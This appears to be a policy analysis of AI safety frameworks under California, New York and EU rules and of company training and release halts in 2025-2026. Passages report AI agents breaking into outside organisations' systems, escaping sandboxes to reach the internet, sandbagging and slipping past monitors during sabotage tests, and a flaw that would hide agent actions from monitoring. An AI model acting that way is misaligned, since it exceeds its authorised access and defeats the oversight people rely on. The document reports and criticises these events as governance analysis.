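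Under the statute, a developer cannot exclude a risk from the definition of catastrophic risk just because a competitor's chatbot provides similar information. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes the risk from information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose AI model. But the statute does not stop a company from writing a competitor exception into its framework.

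The fine is small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2026 was nearly $20 billion, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to these policies. At that rate, Anthropic would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit might cost a company more than the fine. Still, a developer that expected to lose a lead of several months by waiting would have little financial reason to fear the penalty.

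### Which promises the law covers

Companies can choose which of their documents California's SB 53 enforces. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework as the enforceable document and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. Gallagher calls the newer document "significantly thinner", with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. She concludes that Anthropic wrote a vague document for the law to enforce and made its detailed promises elsewhere.

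Anthropic gives a less suspicious reason for the separation. It says it wants the policy to focus on its most important measures against the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and does not adopt any statute's definition of catastrophic risk. It says it deals with SB 53's requirements in separate documents. But it also says the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", which makes the policy's legal status slightly less clear than Gallagher suggests. If her reading is right, the law did not require Anthropic to publish a justification for its February rewrite, though Anthropic did publish a long one.

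OpenAI similarly names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's SB 53, but its promise to halt development of Critical models is in the Preparedness Framework. The attorney general therefore appears unable to sue OpenAI for breaking that promise alone. The attorney general might be able to sue if OpenAI falsely claimed in public that it had kept the promise, because SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

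OpenAI's legal document prohibits deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, with no exception for competitors. It measures the help a model gives to novices seeking biological or chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's chatbot can't change the baseline. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable and reserves the right to make a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a threshold, so a regulator would struggle to prove a breach unless the company's own records contradicted its decision.

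The law seems to encourage companies to write vague promises or make them outside their legal frameworks, because a company that breaks a precise promise in its framework can incur a penalty. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements for what a framework must promise.

Gallagher favours this and cites financial accounting as a model. In the US, an independent board writes the accounting standards under a federal regulator's supervision, so companies do not write the rules they are audited against. She also reports the view of the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's lack of detailed standards may be a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know which standards are best. His argument is reasonable for technical standards, but it is weaker for simpler requirements, such as naming the person who can order a halt or stating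 whether a comparison with a rival may change the safeguards, because these do not depend much on how the technology develops.

### What New York removed from the RAISE Act

New York nearly banned some releases. In June 2025, its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended version does not contain the ban.

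| | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against release | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| The developer's own document | Must write and implement a safety protocol | Must write, publish and comply with a framework |
| Main size test | More than $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
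| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

The loss of the ban matters more than the smaller fines. Because "unreasonable" is vague, companies could have argued that a release was reasonable when a rival already sold something just as dangerous, but they would have had to persuade a court. Under the amended act, as in California, the developer sets the standard and the state can only check whether the developer met it.

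New York's final law closely follows California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. New York's higher maximum penalty for repeated violations is an improvement, but it would still be a minor expense for the largest companies.

Illinois' SB 315 requires audits from 2028, whereas neither California nor New York requires an independent check that a developer has done what its framework says. An auditor with access to internal records could find a skipped test or a safeguard that was documented but never implemented. Gallagher warns that auditing won't help much if the standard has little substance, and expects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it had complied. Audits would be most useful if frameworks made precise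 promises, but the current laws give companies a reason to avoid making them.

These state laws also may not last. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. If Congress followed that recommendation, the legal duty to follow a framework could disappear in the United States, leaving only promises that companies enforce on themselves.

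### When the EU Code lets a company proceed

The EU has the closest thing in current law to a halt commitment. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including large-scale harm to public health or safety. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which contains the halt rule in its Safety and Security chapter.

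Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns this promise into sample text for a company. In that text, the company begins assessing risk when it starts pre-training and makes lighter checks along the way, for example each time the effective computing power behind the model doubles. The promise therefore applies even before a model is released.

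A signatory decides what risk is acceptable by defining measurable tiers for each danger, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors, such as a test that failed to bring out a model's full ability. If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the company must reduce it before proceeding. Under the Code, this means withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model as necessary, adding safeguards, and then assessing the risk again. The company can release the model only if it then finds the risk acceptable.

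The company still makes that finding itself. It also writes the tiers and could set them leniently. The Seoul promise has the same weakness, but here the Commission's AI Office sees the company's reasoning. A signatory must give the office its framework within five business days of confirming it, and do the same with every update. It must also keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art" and record how and why it made each change. The AI Office therefore has grounds to object if a company lowers its standards below good practice, even if the company followed its own procedure.

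The Code makes limited use of comparisons with other models, including one for security. The duty to protect a model against theft does not apply if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is narrower than Google's exception for security, because a model that only equals the best downloadable one still needs protection, and a closed model that a rival sells online doesn't count.

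The Code also requires less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have passed the full assessment. The signatory must know enough about the reference model to compare the two, which is generally possible only if the reference model is its own, has public weights, or comes from a developer that cooperates. The signatory must also have no reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests of dangerous ability and have no known differences that would raise the risk.

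In METR's sample text, a company may skip some outside evaluation for such a model, and OpenAI uses the same test to decide whether a safety report needs updating. These provisions let a company compare its model with a safe one. The Code contains no competitor exception, which would let a company compare its model with a dangerous one. A company could still try to write such an exception into its definition of acceptable risk. Williams and colleagues were unsure whether the Code allows that kind of comparison outside security. The wording suggests that it does not, because the company must assess the risks from its own model, and a rival's carelessness does not reduce those risks.

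### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses is still bound by the AI Act and has to show by other means that it has dealt with systemic risks.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request that a company reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15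 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with California's $1 million for a single violation.

The Code is voluntary, so breaking it is not automatically illegal. The Commission would have to show that the company had infringed the Act, most likely the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If a signatory had ignored its own finding of unacceptable risk, that would be much of the evidence. The Act also lets the Commission issue a decision that makes specific measures binding if a company under scrutiny offers them to reduce a systemic risk. The company could not then amend those measures the way it amends a framework.

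These powers apply only to models that a company places on the EU market, so a developer that trains a dangerous model in California and keeps it there is largely out of the Commission's reach, regardless of the commitments in the developer's framework.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure, which could matter if the company has federal contracts.

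OpenAI credits the accord with some effect. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and presented them as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that claim plausible but points out that the agreements fall short of Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

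Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The arrangement could give the public much better evidence about unreleased models than a framework does, but the terms that Mowshowitz describes do not give Apollo the power to stop training or release.

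### One release under each set of rules

Suppose a developer called Orrin is large enough to be covered by all these laws and has signed both the EU Code and the accord. In its legal framework, Orrin promises not to release a model that could guide novices through making a known biological weapon unless its filters stop at least 95 of 100 attempts. An exception lets Orrin accept a lower figure if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker safeguards, provided Orrin confirms the facts and announces the change. A rival then releases a comparable model whose filters stop 30 of 100 attempts. Orrin confirms this, announces that it is relying on the exception, and releases its own model with filters that stop 60.

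| Rules | Has Orrin broken the law? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California | No | It followed its published framework, including the exception |
| New York, as amended (from 2027) | No | The same |
| New York, as first passed | Possibly | A court could find that the release created an unreasonable risk |
| Illinois (audits from 2028) | Probably not | An audit could confirm that Orrin met the exception's conditions |
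| EU | Probably, unless Orrin can show that the risk is acceptable at 60 | The rival's weak filters do not reduce the risk from Orrin's model |
| White House accord | No | The accord has no legal force |

The American answers hold only if Orrin did what the exception requires. If it had just assumed that the rival's filters were weak, it would have failed to comply with its framework, and California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the violation. If it also claimed to have confirmed the facts, that could be a second violation.

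If the framework had no exception, releasing the model with weaker filters would break California law. But Orrin could lawfully release it by first amending the framework to require 60 instead of 95 and giving competition as the justification. It would not have to prove anything about the rival or keep its own filters stronger than the rival's.

Orrin might also keep its promise and the exception in a voluntary policy, and have a separate legal framework that forbids releasing a model with unacceptable risk, much as OpenAI does. Orrin could not then use the exception as a defence under the legal framework. California would have to show that Orrin had released a model whose risk Orrin itself considered unacceptable, and Orrin could reply that it had judged the risk acceptable at 60.

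In the EU, the AI Office would ask why 95 was necessary before the rival's release but 60 was enough after it. Orrin might have a good answer, such as new evidence that other safeguards would catch most of the remaining attempts. If its only answer was the rival's behaviour, the Commission would have a strong case that Orrin had not properly reduced the risk from its own model. The Commission could then fine Orrin and restrict or withdraw the model. Orrin's lawyers would therefore probably advise the company to release the model in the United States first, and in Europe only when its filters were back at 95.

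## Pauses and releases in 2025 and 2026 compared with the written rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back training or releases in 2026, but only some of these halts resulted from their frameworks. OpenAI paused work on Astra because of a threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Most of the other halts came after an incident or after a company's leaders decided to do more safety work first. In 2025 and 2026, some companies also released models that, under their own written rules, they arguably should have held back or tested again.

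### OpenAI's warning about Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI paused frontier-model inference (the running of a trained model) in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

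OpenAI had a separate reason to pause some work on Astra, which had no part in the break-in. On 7 August, it announced that after a few days of tests, it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights. Activities that met the controls could continue, with monitors reading the model's reasoning and alerting staff to risky actions.

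On 18 August, a "significant number" of Astra workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into the secure environments first. It was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended. It restarted the largest run on 28 August.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary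 account full control.

The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but these examples cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI either had more evidence than it published or chose the more cautious interpretation.

### Whether OpenAI followed its Critical rule

OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never stopped Astra's development completely. On 7 August it presented its measures as a way to carry out "further development of this model" safely.

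OpenAI could say in its defence that it had already met the condition for continuing when the rule began to apply. It did not find that Astra had reached Critical until 1 September, and by then it had defined stricter controls and required work on Astra to meet them.

On a stricter reading, the halt rule applied from early August, because Astra was probably about as capable then as when OpenAI rated it. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had "defined and started implementing" its stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks, so some work on Astra may have continued before those requirements were complete, when it should have stopped if the halt rule already applied.

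Outsiders can't settle the question, because OpenAI appears not to have published a dated document that it calls its Critical standard. Its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September cite the framework when discussing Astra's capability, but none quotes the rule to halt.

The order of events also shows a weakness in the rule. OpenAI restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra four days before it rated Astra Critical. It says the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and there is no sign that it delayed the rating on purpose. But a company following the rule could build its safeguards, restart training, and only then rate its model at the level that requires a halt.

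OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing its doubts within a day and pausing work while the evidence was still uncertain. In *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model on 3 September, OpenAI (2026) said that its framework required safeguards even for internal use of Astra, and that it had paused workloads until they complied. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a published framework leading a company to stop work, though only in part.

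### The decision to release Astra

On the day OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it also judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company declined that day to say when it would release the broadly available version. The rollout began two days later.

OpenAI initially reserved Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, and it warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass the model's refusals on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Requests that Astra did not refuse would still have had to get past OpenAI's other filters and monitoring.

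OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the systems around a test instead of doing their assigned task, as its agents had done in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI relied partly on such monitors to contain the model after release. The company noted that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

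The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the evidence was mixed enough that a reasonable reviewer could have decided either way. The framework leaves the release decision to the company's leadership, and OpenAI's posts do not name the person who approved it. OpenAI did not cite a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason for releasing the model or resuming its training.

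### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped training again in September, less than three weeks after releasing Astra. A research model had exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models while it strengthened its defences.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a more limited assurance than saying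 they could not get out.

OpenAI fixed the problems it had found and resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped. It did not describe the resumption publicly until 23 October. The pause seems to have produced real improvements, since OpenAI found and closed escape routes, but the company itself chose the test, judged the results and restarted training.

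The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an earlier pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found several other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The reviewers published their results on 22 October. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

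OpenAI also decided on 28 September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Four weeks earlier, it had called the original Astra its most aligned model, partly because it was better at staying within its authorised scope. That improvement apparently did not carry over reliably to GPT-6.1 Astra.

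OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra is encouraging because the company acted on its researchers' concerns before the model reached the public. OpenAI's framework would support a delay if the concerns meant that safeguards were insufficient, but KTVU mentions no clause that required one.

### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic also stopped some work after Claude models broke into the systems of three other organisations. It announced the break-ins on 30 July, having found them in a review of 141,000 evaluation runs. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practises during training).

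This pause was narrower than the one in Anthropic's old promise, which covered the scaling of models as a whole. The narrower pause suited the problem well because a model with poorly controlled tools could do damage during training or testing, before anyone considered releasing it. Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy, which includes conditions about rivals, would not have required the pause.

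### Anthropic's delay of pre-training

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks. The company had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January 2027. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Under this condition, safety takes priority over the schedule, but Anthropic decides what counts as enough progress.

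Amodei said that neither an incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the decision. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes how Anthropic is using the time. It is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Before adopting significant new training methods, it also plans to assess whether they are safe and whether it can still monitor the resulting models.

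No particular event forced the halt, so "proactive" is a fair description, but Anthropic made the decision after a summer in which its own models had hacked other organisations, and weeks after METR had reported on its pace of AI development. METR reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The researchers believed that much of the increase came from AI assistance.

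That estimate is close to a threshold in Anthropic's policy, where a doubling in the pace of AI progress is one way for a model to count as "highly capable". But METR looked at one kind of task at one company and compared it with the previous year, while the policy compares overall progress with its pace without significant help from AI. If AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work a year earlier, METR's comparison understates the total effect. Even if Anthropic had crossed the threshold, Appendix A would have required a delay only if there was evidence that its rivals were far behind or well protected.

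No press account of the November delay cites a clause requiring it, and Amodei presented it as voluntary. Nine months after saying it could not promise to pause alone, Anthropic was delaying its next model without waiting for other developers. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. He mentioned rivals to explain how the delay might set Anthropic back, not to limit when it must delay, as the company's policy does.

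Anthropic may have paused releases as well as pre-training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which carries a CNN report, says the company paused the general release of new advanced models. The WPXI report mentions only the training delay. Scripps News also notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its top ones, so it's unclear which releases the pause covers.

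### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also experimenting with a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called this a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

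The wait delays deployment for one internal use, and many older promises did not cover internal use. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and because the wait has a fixed length, it can end before the safety tests are finished. OpenAI has a looser version of the same idea. It requires Astra models to pass alignment tests that can block internal use, and restricts their use for an initial period before making them widely available inside the company as coding agents.

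A 14-day wait would delay Anthropic's research by much less than 14 days, because staff can keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make capability research 20% faster. Anthropic would then lose 20% of 14 days, or 2.8 days of progress at the old pace. If the new model would double the pace, Anthropic would lose 14 days of progress at the old pace, which it could make up in a week once it started using the model. The rule therefore delays research more when a new model speeds it up more, which is sensible for a speed limit.

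The main benefit of the two-week wait is probably time for testing. A badly behaved model could do lasting damage if it helped write the code or design the training for its successor, and two weeks might be enough to notice obvious problems. The wait would be a stronger safeguard if Anthropic also had to complete specified tests before it ended.

### Other delays, including two imposed by government

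Meta also delayed the launch of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, an ETV Bharat report from September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentioned the delay while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown. Meta had disclosed in August that Muse hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access, but any link between that incident and the delay is a guess.

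In an earlier case, in July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely delayed a model whose weights it planned to publish. Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek account of a TechCrunch story, reports that Altman wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas because the company could not recall the weights once they were out. On the day he announced the delay, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released the weights of a rival model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding benchmarks.

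In two other cases, the American government made the decision. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These were the only halts in this section that an outsider could impose, and they relied on government power rather than the companies' promises.

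### The halts side by side

The government imposed two of the halts in the table, and the companies chose the others. No company cited a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to resume. A dash means unknown.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What ended it | Required or chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Need for more safety tests | Release | Indefinite when announced | — | Chosen in advance |
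| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Export controls | Access to the models | Several weeks | Access restored | Required by government |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Officials' finding about its capabilities | Full rollout | — | Restricted tiers allowed a partial release | Required by government |
| OpenAI after Hugging Face | Break-in by its agents | Reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks | Stronger security and monitoring | Chosen after an incident |
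| OpenAI's largest training run | The break-in and concerns about Astra | One reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | Chosen, though the framework may have required it |
| Astra, from 7 August | Critical capability not ruled out | Work that did not meet new controls | Varied | Compliance with the controls | At least partly required by the framework |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Followed break-ins by its models | Higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations | Several weeks | — | Chosen after an incident |
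| Muse | Safety and security concerns | Release | — | — | — |
| OpenAI, September | A model's unauthorised internet access | Training and internal inference of frontier models | 11 days | Security tests and fixes | Chosen after an incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' safety concerns | Release | — | — | Apparently chosen, before release |
| Anthropic's next model | No specific incident | Pre-training | At least six weeks | Enough safety progress, as Anthropic judges it | Chosen in advance |
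| Anthropic's trial wait | A new frontier model finishes training | Its use in capability research | 14 days | The period expires | Chosen in advance |

The known training halts that followed an incident lasted between 11 days and several weeks, which was long enough to repair a security fault but perhaps too short to solve a basic problem with how models behave. Anthropic's November delay is the only case in the table where a company chose to halt a major training stage without being prompted by a specific incident or test result.

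### Releases that went ahead despite the text

Companies also released models when their frameworks seemed to call for more caution. Gallagher describes several such cases, which are relevant to whether written rules or leaders' judgement better explains the halts.

In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control may be greater for a model that acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do. Her objection is persuasive, and if the limit had no exception for coding models, the release looks like a clear breach.

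In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity. Its framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of such a model. OpenAI said the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the requirement only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

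The wording of OpenAI's framework mostly supports the critics. Autonomy appears only in the description of the risk beside the requirement, not in the requirement itself. Elsewhere the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High or Critical, but it lists this as a response to long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's reading has some basis. The larger problem is that OpenAI resolved the ambiguity in its own favour, and no independent body could decide the matter before the release.

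Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. In February 2026 an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that it had also run additional ones. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. Google may have done the tests, but users couldn't see the results during that week.

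### What the voluntary halts show about commitment

The halts were costly, which is the best reason to take them seriously. OpenAI said its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that its new monitoring used roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Amodei wrote of "costly delays". A company that cared only about its competitive position could have added a few safeguards and kept training, especially since its rivals were close behind.

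The events of 2026 also weaken the common prediction that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued this in 2024. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its stock market debut, and its shares rose 15.9% that day. The six-week delay evidently did not cause a sell-off, but one day's price is weak evidence of what investors thought of it, and they may react differently to a six-month pause.

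The opposing view is that the halts show how little the written rules matter. Anthropic delayed its next model after deleting its promise to pause, while xAI released a model despite having adopted a numerical limit one week earlier. On this view, the priorities of company leaders and the pressure on them may explain such decisions better than the written rules do.

The framework's Critical threshold gave OpenAI a defined point at which to warn the public and restrict work on Astra, and OpenAI did both before it was certain that the model had crossed that threshold. The halt rule was weaker because it largely let OpenAI decide how much work to pause and what standard to meet before resuming. The framework seems to have influenced when OpenAI acted more than how much work it stopped.

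It is also hard to know how voluntary some of these decisions were. By late July the government had already suspended two Anthropic models and delayed one of OpenAI's, so the companies had reason to fear further intervention. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. Halts made after several public break-ins are good evidence that companies respond to incidents, but weaker evidence of what they would do if a dangerous result appeared only in private tests and a rival was about to overtake them.

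### The proposals for pacing AI development

The companies' leaders also want rules that would apply to their rivals. In a September essay, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to employees', that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed on its own only to giving evaluators this access, and has since begun working with them. Altman pledged to do the same.

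Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned these ideas into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Companies would assess their risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block training as well as release if they judged the risk unacceptable. He also wants to stop models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

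This proposal closely resembles the promise that Anthropic removed from its policy in February, except that a regulator would enforce it on every company. It fits Anthropic's argument that a pause works only if rivals must pause too. Amodei did not make the company's own steps conditional on such a law. The training delay and the 14-day wait are already under way or planned, though he describes the company's actions as first steps that it hopes to "formalize over time".

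Mowshowitz supports parts of the legislative plan, including Amodei's view that federal law should leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. He is less convinced by the strategy behind it. Amodei argues that a leading company can get others to adopt better practices, but concedes that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so in his view spreading them does not justify the acceleration.

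Altman and Brockman published their proposal for industry-wide limits on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Lotz's account describes no limit that OpenAI would adopt before its rivals did. OpenAI's *Our principles* says the company expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". It specifies no trigger and does not promise that OpenAI will stop if the others refuse.

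Amodei still rejects a general halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike Appendix A, this statement has no exception for rivals, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe.
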